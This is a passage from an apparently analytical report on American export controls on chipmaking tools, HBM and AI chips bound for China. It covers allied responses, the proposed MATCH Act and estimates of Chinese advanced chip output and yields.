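The United States had used the same method in February 2022, when it applied foreign direct product rules to a wide range of goods for Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. It exempted partners that had committed to substantially similar controls, including the EU, Britain and Japan. South Korea was not on the original list, so its companies faced American licensing for their own products. Washington added it in early March, little more than a week after the rules came out, after Seoul announced matching measures.

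The method worked quickly against Russia, but that was an easier case. The partners already wanted to punish it, and a war in Europe gave them a public reason to act together. China was the largest market for many of the companies affected by the 2024 rules, and several governments did not share the American aim of holding back China's chip industry. South Korea took 21 months after the December rules to add a broad set of chipmaking tools to its control list.

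### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor can do calculations much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so an expensive processor that relies on ordinary memory is idle much of the time. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the delay because its stacks of memory chips sit beside the processor in the same package, where more than a thousand data lines can run between the two.

BIS controls HBM by its bandwidth density:

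bandwidth density = gigabytes transferred per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres

An HBM stack needs a licence if its bandwidth in gigabytes a second, divided by its area in square millimetres, is above 2. An HBM2 stack that moves 256 gigabytes a second and covers about 92 square millimetres has a ratio of roughly 2.8. The ratio for HBM2E, the next generation, is about 4. BIS said every HBM stack then in production was over the limit.

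A narrow exception covers stacks below 3.3, which would include that HBM2 stack. The exporter must be American or from one of a group of allied countries that includes South Korea. It must ship the memory directly to the company that packages the chip, and the finished product must not be a restricted AI processor. If the packaging company is from outside the allied group, the exporter must take back the finished products and count the stacks. If the count is off by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before shipping more.

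The policy is a presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want HBM for AI processors. Huawei's Ascend 910B used HBM2E from Samsung at the time, according to Rhodium Group.

Samsung and SK Hynix came under the HBM control through an older foreign direct product rule for AI chips, not through the two new rules for tools. BIS exempted no countries from the HBM requirement and did not explain why. The most likely reason is that only Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron made HBM in quantity. Exempting South Korea would have left Micron as the only one that needed a licence, and South Korea had no control of its own to replace the American one.

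South Korea's industry ministry told companies that HBM made anywhere could fall under American rules, because nearly all chipmakers use American technology, software and equipment, according to *Hàn Quốc ứng phó với biện pháp kiểm soát xuất khẩu chíp*, a report by KBS World's Vietnamese service. The ministry expected some effect on HBM makers but thought they could switch to forms of export that the rules allowed.

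The HBM controls are the clearest case of the United States closing a gap without an ally's help. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* still described Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as barred from selling HBM into China, and reported that no Chinese company could make it in volume. Compelling foreign companies to comply was easier than it would have been for tools, because BIS had only two to deal with and both depend on American equipment.

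### What Seoul has done since

Within days of the December rules, South Korean toolmakers asked their government for more help. That month the ministry also announced plans to require export approval in 21 additional advanced fields, including quantum computers and 3D printing, according to Asia Business Daily's *Export controls on 21 advanced technologies and items including quantum computers*.

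The most important change for chips took effect on 1 September 2026. BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the newly controlled tools, including some lithography machines, protective films for EUV masks, machines that grow silicon layers, and eight kinds of deposition equipment. Many resemble items that Japan began requiring export licences for in 2023, such as machines that deposit cobalt, tungsten and ruthenium.

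South Korea also changed its control on AI chips, which it measures by total processing performance (TPP), a score for how much calculation a chip can do. A chip now needs a licence if it scores 6,000 or more, whereas previously it needed one only if it also exchanged data with other chips at high speed. The American threshold is 4,800, and the United States also controls some weaker chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area. A chip that scores 5,000 could therefore leave South Korea without a Korean licence, but *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026), by the law firm Yulchon, warns exporters that the American rules may still apply to it.

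Neither firm mentions HBM among the additions, so the restriction on Korean HBM still depends on American law. The new tool entries may help South Korea qualify for an exemption from the listed-tools rule, but only partly. Equivalence also requires matching the American policy on licence applications, and the amendment, as Yulchon describes it, covers the control list and exporters' duties to check their customers.

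Seoul has reasons to move slowly. The US Commerce Department has held up permits for American tools that SK Hynix needs to expand its large chip plant in Dalian, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. push to tighten chip restrictions on China*. The company reportedly wants to use earnings from its Chinese plants to help pay for a factory in New York state. Seoul can more easily ask Washington for those permits if the two governments are not also arguing about controls, but a strict Korean policy on China could invite Chinese retaliation against the same plants.

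### AI chips in transit

Allied export law matters less for finished AI chips than for chipmaking tools. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and TSMC makes them with American equipment, so American rules cover nearly all of them wherever they are. These rules are hard to enforce because a buyer in a third country can lawfully order servers and then send them on to China, and American officials have no police powers in Penang or Singapore.

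The three main transit points deal with this differently. Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025 to export, tranship or carry through its territory high-performance AI chips of American origin. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Singapore has said it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but in February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. Taiwan, where breaking American export law is not a crime, has also relied on charges such as fraud.

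Fraud charges work only if somebody lied. If the seller, shipper and buyer all know that the servers are going to China, there may be no victim. Malaysia's permit requirement covers that case because shipping without a permit is itself the offence.

The Trump administration responded with its own rule, effective 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, except for deals involving only preapproved companies. The rule also covers Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. A data centre anywhere needs a licence for the chips if it gives these companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

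The 2024 rules offered to exempt countries whose governments matched American controls on tools. In the new rule, the Commerce Department threatens measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the department can add more destinations.

### Evidence that the rules changed sales

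Public figures do not isolate the effect of the December 2024 tool rules. There is little reason to expect a large effect in existing figures, because ASML and Tokyo Electron were exempt. The suppliers most exposed to the rules were smaller companies in places such as Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea.

Rhodium Group has better evidence on the earlier controls. Between early 2022 and early 2024, the average price of ASML's non-EUV machines rose by about 20% worldwide, but the average price of the lithography machines that China imported rose by more than 200%, mostly because Chinese plants were buying more advanced models. For advanced tools in general, the trend peaked in the second half of 2023 and levelled off in 2024. Rhodium Group thinks this may be partly due to the matching American, Dutch and Japanese restrictions, though the end of a buying rush would produce much the same pattern.

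The rules probably increased HBM sales at first. Huawei and other Chinese designers had reportedly been stockpiling since early 2024, and BIS gave suppliers until 31 December to comply. Huawei now ships HBM of its own design without saying who makes it, which suggests it can no longer rely on buying from Samsung.

The quickest measurable reaction was to the November 2026 rule, which covers chips, not tools. Chip plants must now presume that certain designs made with 16/14-nanometre processes or finer are AI chips, and many Chinese designers can no longer rebut that presumption. Within days TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers that some deliveries, including phone processors, would stop while they applied for licences, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. The Vanguard USA's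 *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), citing *Nikkei Asia*, says that TSMC also held shipments to designers outside China, though the company had not confirmed this. These are pauses, and the *Financial Times*' industry source expected officials to approve the phone chips.

### Subsidiaries of listed companies

The December 2024 rules relied on warning signs to stop listed companies from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. For example, exporters had to investigate if a new customer shared senior engineers with a listed company, or if a bridge or tunnel joined an older plant to an advanced one.

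On 30 September 2025 BIS published a more general solution, usually called the Affiliates Rule. Any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations would automatically face the same restrictions as its owners (BIS, 2025). Their stakes are added together, including those held through intermediate companies. If one listed company holds 30% of a chip plant and another holds 25%, the plant is restricted even though neither controls it. Where the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, so a subsidiary of a Footnote 5 organisation could also come under the wider controls on foreign-made tools.

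The Affiliates Rule also applied to companies in allied countries. Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS had put on the Entity List in December 2024, owned the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, so the rule would restrict Nexperia even if BIS did not list it separately.

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for one year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own export restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic products. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises exporters to prepare for the rule's return, since BIS has not repealed it. Until then, sales to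 an unlisted subsidiary of SMIC or Huawei are restricted only if another control covers them, such as the one on supplying advanced plants.

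## The MATCH Act: a deadline for allies to match American controls

In April 2026 Republicans and Democrats in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. It would give allied governments a deadline to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to extend its own restrictions to their companies, including ASML and Tokyo Electron, which the December 2024 rules exempted. Congressional leaders have since agreed to put a version of the bill into the annual defence package, but Congress had not passed the package by 6 December 2026.

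### The Senate timetable

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) counts its deadlines from the day the bill becomes law. The dates in the last column assume, for illustration, that the president signs it on 20 December 2026.

| Days | Step | Illustrative date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce and State departments open talks with allied suppliers | 20 December 2026 |
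| 60 | They send Congress a list of covered tools and plants | 18 February 2027 |
| 90 | They brief Congress on the talks and on possible incentives for allies | 20 March 2027 |
| 150 | Commerce tightens controls on American companies; both departments certify where each ally stands | 19 May 2027 |
| 240 | Last date for certification if they use the one extension | 17 August 2027 |

American negotiators would ask each ally to restrict covered tools for the whole of China, and to refuse licences for shipping any other item under American jurisdiction to certain Chinese plants or servicing it there. An ally could use a different legal form if its controls had "the same practical effect". The Dutch government could therefore keep a rule that names no country, as long as it refused licence applications for China.

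By day 150, the departments would have to certify whether an ally had adopted the controls. If it had not, they would also have to find that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would materially undermine American security. Commerce would have to act against an ally's companies only after the departments certified that the ally had not adopted the controls. An administration that wanted to spare the Netherlands could leave the certificate unsigned. That would breach the deadline, but the bill sets no automatic consequence for doing so.

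The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the Defense and Energy departments agreed. To do so, they would have to certify that the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and tell Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling. Chinese plants bought heavily in the months before the Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 took effect, and eight months would give them another chance to stockpile.

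If the talks failed, Commerce would have to issue regulations that:

- control the ally's covered tools for the whole of China, either directly or by restricting how toolmakers may use essential American components
- require a licence for servicing at covered plants, and refuse it
- prohibit shipments of other items within American reach to those plants.

American jurisdiction would cover every foreign item with any American content, and every item containing a chip presumably made with the help of American technology. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could hardly escape it by replacing American parts, because its machines would still need chips.

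Commerce "may" end or ease the American controls if an ally adopts equivalent ones, but it would not have to. To be equivalent, an ally's controls would need a policy of refusing sales, so a Dutch government that kept approving some sales of the NXT:1980i would probably not qualify. If an ally later weakened its controls, Commerce would have to restore the American ones within 60 days of concluding that it had done so.

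### Covered tools and covered plants

The Senate bill covers a tool if American controls can reach it and the countries of concern, including China, cannot make an adequate substitute. To be adequate, the substitute must be produced in large enough quantities to meet 75% of those countries' demand, and it must be good enough that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be willing to choose it over the market leader's tool. Chinese toolmakers fell far short of 75% in 2023, so officials who applied this test strictly could cover most foreign chipmaking tools.

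The tools that the MATCH Act covers from the start include every tool that already needs an American licence for the whole of China, all immersion DUV machines, equipment for cobalt deposition, the machines that make the vertical connections in high-bandwidth memory, and cryogenic etchers, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures. The ban would extend to older immersion models such as ASML's NXT:1965Ci, which need no Dutch licence today.

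The definition of a covered plant is wider than "a plant that makes advanced chips". It includes:

- any Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced-node chips
- any plant of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC (Yangtze Memory), Huawei or Hua Hong, a large contract chipmaker, whatever it makes
- any site of a Chinese toolmaker
- any plant of a company with a joint venture, research agreement or similar arrangement with one of these firms.

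The Senate bill would bar an SMIC plant that makes only 28-nanometre chips from buying many American and allied tools it can buy now, even if the plant had no link to the company's advanced lines. The provision on Chinese toolmakers would also do much to close the gap on components that Kevin Wolf identified in 2023, because German and Japanese suppliers could no longer sell Chinese toolmakers parts that fall under American jurisdiction. Read literally, the last category would even cover the Chinese plants of a Western company with a Huawei research contract.

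The countrywide ban on tools exempts existing plants in China owned by companies based elsewhere, such as Samsung and SK Hynix. It would not exempt plants that these companies built after the bill became law.

### An allied citizen on a Chinese payroll

Neither the Senate bill nor the House versions contain a rule about nationality or employment. A Dutch or Japanese citizen could still take a job at SMIC, manage its staff or design its chips without an American licence. A Dutch executive there could also approve the purchase of a foreign machine, which an American in the same job could not do, although the toolmaker might be unable to ship it.

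The bill is less clear on repairs, because its servicing clause depends on the machine and the plant and does not mention who does the work. The bill defines servicing as any work on equipment, "whether in-person or remote", including calibration, repair, training, troubleshooting and "process adjustments", and makes no exception for a plant's own staff. Read literally, the clause would require a licence for any engineer on SMIC's payroll, Dutch or Chinese, to recalibrate an ASML machine. The definition is also broader than the American rule on persons, which probably does not cover an engineer who only adjusts production recipes.

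Commerce would have to decide in its regulations whether the clause applies to in-house maintenance. It would have little chance of enforcing the clause against Chinese staff in Shanghai. A Dutch employee of SMIC would be easier to punish if they travelled to the United States or had assets there, but Dutch police would have no Dutch offence to investigate. American officials have far more influence over ASML, which cannot build its machines without American parts. The bill would therefore mainly affect the two engineers in the earlier example who work for ASML, and would have little effect on the Dutch engineer who works directly for the plant.

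Allied governments would also find servicing the hardest part to match. The Netherlands can already refuse licences for special parts and software, but not for labour alone. Amending the EU's rules on technical assistance would take much longer than 150 days, so the Dutch government would probably have to argue that withholding parts and software had the same practical effect as banning the servicing itself.

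### From the first bills to the committee's version

Michael Baumgartner, a Washington state Republican and the bill's main House sponsor, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April. Three weeks later the House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced it with a milder text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The committee adopted a further Baumgartner amendment by voice vote and approved the bill 36 to 8, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The bill was one of the more divisive that day, when eight others passed 44 to 0. The last column below describes the substitute before Baumgartner's amendment.

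| | Senate bill | House bill as introduced | House committee substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of tools and plants | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| What triggers American controls | A finding that talks with a particular ally have failed | Any ally's failure to match | Any ally's failure to match |
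| Policy on export licences that allies must match | Refusal | Refusal | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence required and refused | Licence required and refused | Licence required |
| Huawei and Hua Hong named in the definition of plants | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expiry | None | After five years | After five years |

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the House and Senate versions as identical in substance, with the Senate version putting more emphasis on positive incentives. That is roughly right for the bills as introduced, except for the trigger, but not for the committee's substitute, which gives allies three more months and lets officials approve exceptional exports.

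If Japan matched the American controls and the Netherlands did not, the Senate bill would impose servicing licences only on the Dutch side. The House texts would require a licence for "all servicing" at the listed plants once any ally fell short, so Tokyo Electron could need American permission even though Japan had complied.

The committee dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etchers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Its substitute text still covers immersion DUV machines, using the parameters of an existing American control entry but removing the one on overlay, so a machine's overlay accuracy no longer affects whether it is covered. The substitute covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC plants only if American end-user or end-use controls already restricted them on 1 January 2026, and Huawei's plants only if they make advanced chips or tools.

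The substitute is unclear about whether officials should presume denial when they review servicing applications. Its main clauses require a licence for servicing but set no policy of refusal. However, the departments would also have to certify each year that officials review these applications "under the same standard", in a paragraph that follows one on the presumption of denial for exports. Tom's Hardware read the amended bill as extending that presumption to servicing. The substitute also suggests that Commerce could apply an existing American rule against servicing illegally exported items to foreign engineers. That might work for a smuggled machine, but the rule is hard to apply to the hundreds of machines that ASML shipped lawfully.

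A June draft amendment from Baumgartner would also have American officials consult partners and allies during the first review (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

### The version in the defence bill

Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for half a century, so legislators often attach other bills to it. In July the House passed its $1.15 trillion version, mainly on party lines, while the Senate's was stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). That month the Senate's managers planned to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to their version (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In August three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, urged House leaders to keep all three bills in the final text (Chalfant, *Right-leaning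 US groups push chip curbs*, 2026).

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. He gave it on 3 December, Eastland reported for Bloomberg. Her sources said that the three bills had changed little, except that the MATCH Act would now require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted tools. Earlier wording would have banned them from doing so.

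This brings the bill close to the House committee's April text. The bill's effect depends on how officials treat the licence applications. Commerce already presumes denial for Chinese-owned advanced plants under section 744.23. If it did the same for ASML's engineers, the licence requirement would be almost a ban. If it approved most applications, Dutch servicing would continue much as before, but the American government could withdraw its permission at any time.

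As of 6 December 2026, the final text was not public and neither chamber had voted on it. A vote may come around mid-December, according to *ASML Aktie* (2026), a German investor report. Other disputes could still delay the package. For example, twelve senators want to remove its provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*.

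### Equal rules for toolmakers

Like the Semiconductor Industry Association in 2023, the sponsors argue that unequal rules hurt American companies without protecting anyone, because Dutch and Japanese competitors take over the business. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, adds that controls on named companies invite Beijing to use front companies, which would be pointless under a countrywide ban. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China would be unable to make its own chips for years without these machines. That overstates the case, because Chinese plants already own many of them.

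The allies' record is better support for a deadline. The Netherlands took over licensing of the NXT:1980i only after Washington claimed control of it, and the Biden administration's 2024 request to end servicing produced no general limit. Earlier American officials had no statutory deadline to point to when they negotiated. The sponsors also treat security as a shared interest, since chips made on Dutch machines could end up in weapons that threaten Europe as well as the United States.

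ChinaTalk estimates that companies earn up to 25% of their income from servicing Chinese plants. This is probably too high for ASML, which earns about 25% of its revenue from services worldwide. American toolmakers would gain less from the bill than the argument about fairness suggests, because they would also face new restrictions. Even if every ally complied, Commerce would have to extend its controls on their covered tools to the whole of China and tighten the restrictions on listed plants. Lam and KLA would lose sales to older Chinese plants that they can still supply, and might not make them up elsewhere.

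### Controls agreed between allies

The Dutch government accepts export controls on China but objects to Washington deciding them. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on stopping the bill (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Dutch ministers had gone to Washington twice by June (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands could not accept the law taking effect (Omroep Brabant, *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen*).

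The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense* quotes him and several other European politicians, mostly from Reuters reports. Šefčovič also said that the EU had effective controls and that "there is no leakage". This may be true of the smuggling of complete machines, but the sponsors' complaint is mainly about lawful sales, which his answer does not address.

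France supports the Dutch position. President Emmanuel Macron said, without naming the United States, that Europe must show solidarity with a member state under economic pressure. Germany also has a stake because Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML with optics and lasers, could come under the rules too, according to UA.News's summary of a *Politico* report. The bill covers components as well as finished machines and counts any friendly country that makes them as an allied supplier.

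If American law can govern a Dutch machine because of one chip inside it, a later Congress could apply the same reasoning to other products and other countries. Allied officials would also have less reason to share intelligence or help with enforcement if Washington overruled them. The weakness of the European position is that agreement has been slow, especially on servicing.

### The Nvidia H200 sales

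In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips, which are powerful AI processors, to China. The American government would receive 25% of the proceeds, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). European critics ask why ASML should give up sales of machines that help China make AI chips while an American company sells China better chips. These critics include Sjoerdsma and two members of the European Parliament whom IO+ cites, Bart Groothuis of the Netherlands and Bernd Lange of Germany.

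Selling chips to China while withholding the tools to make them does not fit well with the security argument for the MATCH Act, because a Chinese military laboratory can use an H200 whether or not China made it. A government could defend the policy on commercial and strategic grounds. A chip adds a fixed amount of computing power, whereas a lithography machine can help make chips for many years, and a country that buys its chips abroad has less reason to build its own industry.

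The bill's supporters in Congress are more consistent than the administration. The same defence package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and comparable chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. The act would not cover the H200, an older chip by one generation that officials have licensed case by case. Nvidia told investors in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200s, so the Dutch complaint describes current trade less accurately than it did when Trump announced the sales. The package would still let the president approve H200 sales.

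### The president's freedom to bargain

Some critics in Washington object to Congress taking these decisions away from the president. In January 2026 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post saying that a different bill, on AI chip exports, would handicap Trump in dealing with China. The objection applies more strongly to the MATCH Act, which would set both the restrictions and the timetable for imposing them on allies.

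The critics want to protect the president's freedom to bargain with export controls, as the administration did in the 2025 trade truce when it suspended the Affiliates Rule to regain access to China's rare earths. Under the MATCH Act, a president could not offer Beijing looser controls on SMIC's plants, or give the Netherlands more time in return for help on another matter. ChinaTalk points out that no future administration could undo the existing controls on its own either.

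Supporters want the president to lose that freedom. Beijing has less reason to withhold rare earths if the president cannot trade chipmaking tools for them. A fixed rule can also help American diplomats, who can tell The Hague that Congress has left them no choice. Both arguments are weaker for the December version, because officials could grant or refuse servicing licences as they chose. ChinaTalk also expects the administration to do no more than the minimum to enforce new controls on allied companies.

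In 2025 Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to drop the Gain AI Act, a bill giving American buyers priority for AI chips, from that year's defence package. An administration usually asks for such changes during negotiations between the two chambers, and according to Eastland the MATCH Act has survived that stage.

### What ASML and Beijing stand to lose

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that revenue could fall by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. IO+ attributes this to a full servicing ban, but the estimate is too large for that and probably also includes lost sales of new machines. ASML's service revenue in China is $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, or roughly 3–4% of its 2025 sales. IO+ also reports a separate estimate that up to $9 billion of Chinese sales are at risk.

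Investors seemed fairly calm. *ASML Aktie* reports that the company's shares rose 3.4% on 3 December and were up about 35% since the start of the year. Demand from outside China may explain these gains better than investors' views of the bill.

Beijing's strongest argument is directed at Europe. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, that American pressure risks turning economic cooperation into a geopolitical tool and undermining trust among allies. China has itself used trade as a geopolitical tool through its controls on rare earths, but European governments can share the concern without trusting Beijing. After Berendsen's visit, the Dutch and Chinese governments reaffirmed their consultations on export controls, so the dispute has already given China a diplomatic opening.

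### How the Netherlands, the EU and China could respond

The Dutch government would prefer to stop the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", planned to write to Congress and said he would raise it at the G20 summit in Miami. According to UA.News, European officials feared that their objections would arrive too late for the vote. If the bill passes, the Netherlands could tighten its own licensing before the deadline, as it did with the NXT:1980i in 2024. The Dutch government would then keep control of licensing decisions but give the United States most of what it wants.

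The Dutch government has also asked the EU to quickly examine which protective instruments it could use. Sjoerdsma wants a joint European response. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said all EU instruments remained available but that France would not "react impulsively". Two laws are the obvious ones for the EU to consider.

The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with foreign laws that the EU has listed, mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The European Commission could propose adding the MATCH Act to the list. If it were added, ASML would have to break either American or European law unless the Commission allowed it to comply with the American one. But when the EU extended the statute in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, many large European companies left Iran anyway because they needed the American market. ASML depends on American light sources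 for its machines, so it would have even less choice.

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 would put pressure on the American government instead of on ASML. It lets the EU respond with tariffs or limits on services, investment and public contracts when a foreign country uses trade measures to force a member state to change its policy. The MATCH Act fits that description closely, because it threatens trade controls unless the Netherlands changes its own. But the procedure takes months and needs a qualified majority of member governments, many of which have no chip industry and depend on the United States for defence.

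China could act faster, using its 2026 decrees against complying with foreign sanctions. If Commerce refused ASML a licence to maintain SMIC's machines, China could penalise the company for cancelling its maintenance contract, while continuing the work could bring American penalties. Chinese authorities could also seize ASML's assets in China. Sjoerdsma said the Chinese officials he had spoken to regarded the bill as an American matter, and he saw no sign that China planned to retaliate against the Netherlands. That could change if the Dutch government adopted the restrictions as its own.

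The Wassenaar Arrangement is too slow and includes Russia, so allies who want an agreement need another place to negotiate it. One alternative is Pax Silica, a group that the State Department launched in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for AI, from minerals to finished chips. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands attended its first meeting. Such a group could combine export controls with investment or market access, the sort of incentives that Wolf said Washington had failed to offer in 2023. But Pax Silica's founding declaration is not binding, and its members would have to negotiate common licensing rules and a policy on servicing from scratch.

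## What the gaps have done for Chinese chip production

SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022, before the American rules of that October opened most of the gaps. It made them on foreign machines it had bought earlier. The gaps may explain much of the growth in output since then, but they do not explain why China can make advanced chips at all.

### Current output

Estimates of China's advanced chip production differ. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and finer at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. In February 2026 sources told *Nikkei* that the whole country's output of such chips was under 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). They said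 China wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years and add another 500,000 by 2030. Some of the difference may come from comparing capacity with output, since a plant can own machines that it has not yet installed or cannot use fully.

SMIC's accounts do not settle the question because they cover every kind of chip it makes. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state newspaper *Global Times*. But SMIC attributed most of the previous quarter's growth to products such as power-management chips, Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* reported. SMIC was then still the only Chinese company mass-producing 7-nanometre logic chips. Hua Hong has reportedly started too, though its volumes were expected to be small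 at first, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI processors in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million processors for Nvidia. Huawei's processors are also much weaker, so its 2026 output would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Epoch AI based its estimate on how much memory Huawei could obtain.

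| Processor | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled before the American controls, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM, from CXMT and the smaller XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the 2026 processors therefore depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in. Gaps in allied law did not create either supply, because Chinese companies bought the stockpile before any government restricted it, and smuggling already breaks American rules. TSMC made many of the logic dies in earlier Ascend processors, and Huawei did not get those through gaps in allied law either. It obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo.

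### The chips on one wafer

The yield of a process is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made with older lithography machines at about 40%, against a usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times in December 2026. A worked example shows what this costs. Each Ascend 910C contains two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres. A wafer has a radius of 150 millimetres, and dies at its edge are incomplete, so a common approximation for the number of whole dies is

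candidate dies = (π × 150² ÷ A) − (π × 300 ÷ √(2A))

where A is the area of one die in square millimetres. This gives 106 minus 26, or about 80 candidates. At a yield of 40%, 32 of them work, enough for 16 processors. At 80%, 64 work, enough for 32.

Larger dies have lower yields because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, then

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre. A yield of 40% at 665 square millimetres implies about 58% at 400, the approximate size of each die in the newer Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose the smaller dies for this reason.

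| | 665 mm² die (Ascend 910C) | 400 mm² die (Ascend 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Working dies, if the larger die yields 40% | 32 | 82 |
| Working dies, if the larger die yields 80% | 64 | 125 |

These figures are only an illustration, because the insiders did not say what die size they meant and chip designers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

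At the lower yields, Huawei's 1.5 million processors would take about 4,400 wafers a month, or 5,500 if one processor in five fails during packaging. That is little more than a quarter of *Nikkei*'s upper limit for Chinese output, which fits Epoch AI's conclusion that memory, not logic, limits Huawei's production. Other companies have trouble getting wafers, though. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill.

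Maintenance affects yield because small losses at each step add up. If a chip goes through 80 lithography steps and 99.7% of chips survive each one, 79% survive them all, but if 99% survive each step, only 45% do. Real steps differ, and other machines spoil chips too. Still, a loss of less than one percentage point per step could account for the whole difference between a normal yield and the one reported for Chinese plants. A machine that has drifted slightly out of alignment can easily cause such a loss.

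The finest wires in SMIC's newest process repeat every 32.5 nanometres, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). Two exposures on an immersion machine can't print wires that close together, so accurate machines are even more important for this process.

### Evidence that the controls work despite the gaps

By McGuire's count, the leading chipmakers were two process generations ahead of China in 2019 and three ahead in November 2025. They were five ahead of the most advanced generation China can make without capacity limits, presumably 14 nanometres.

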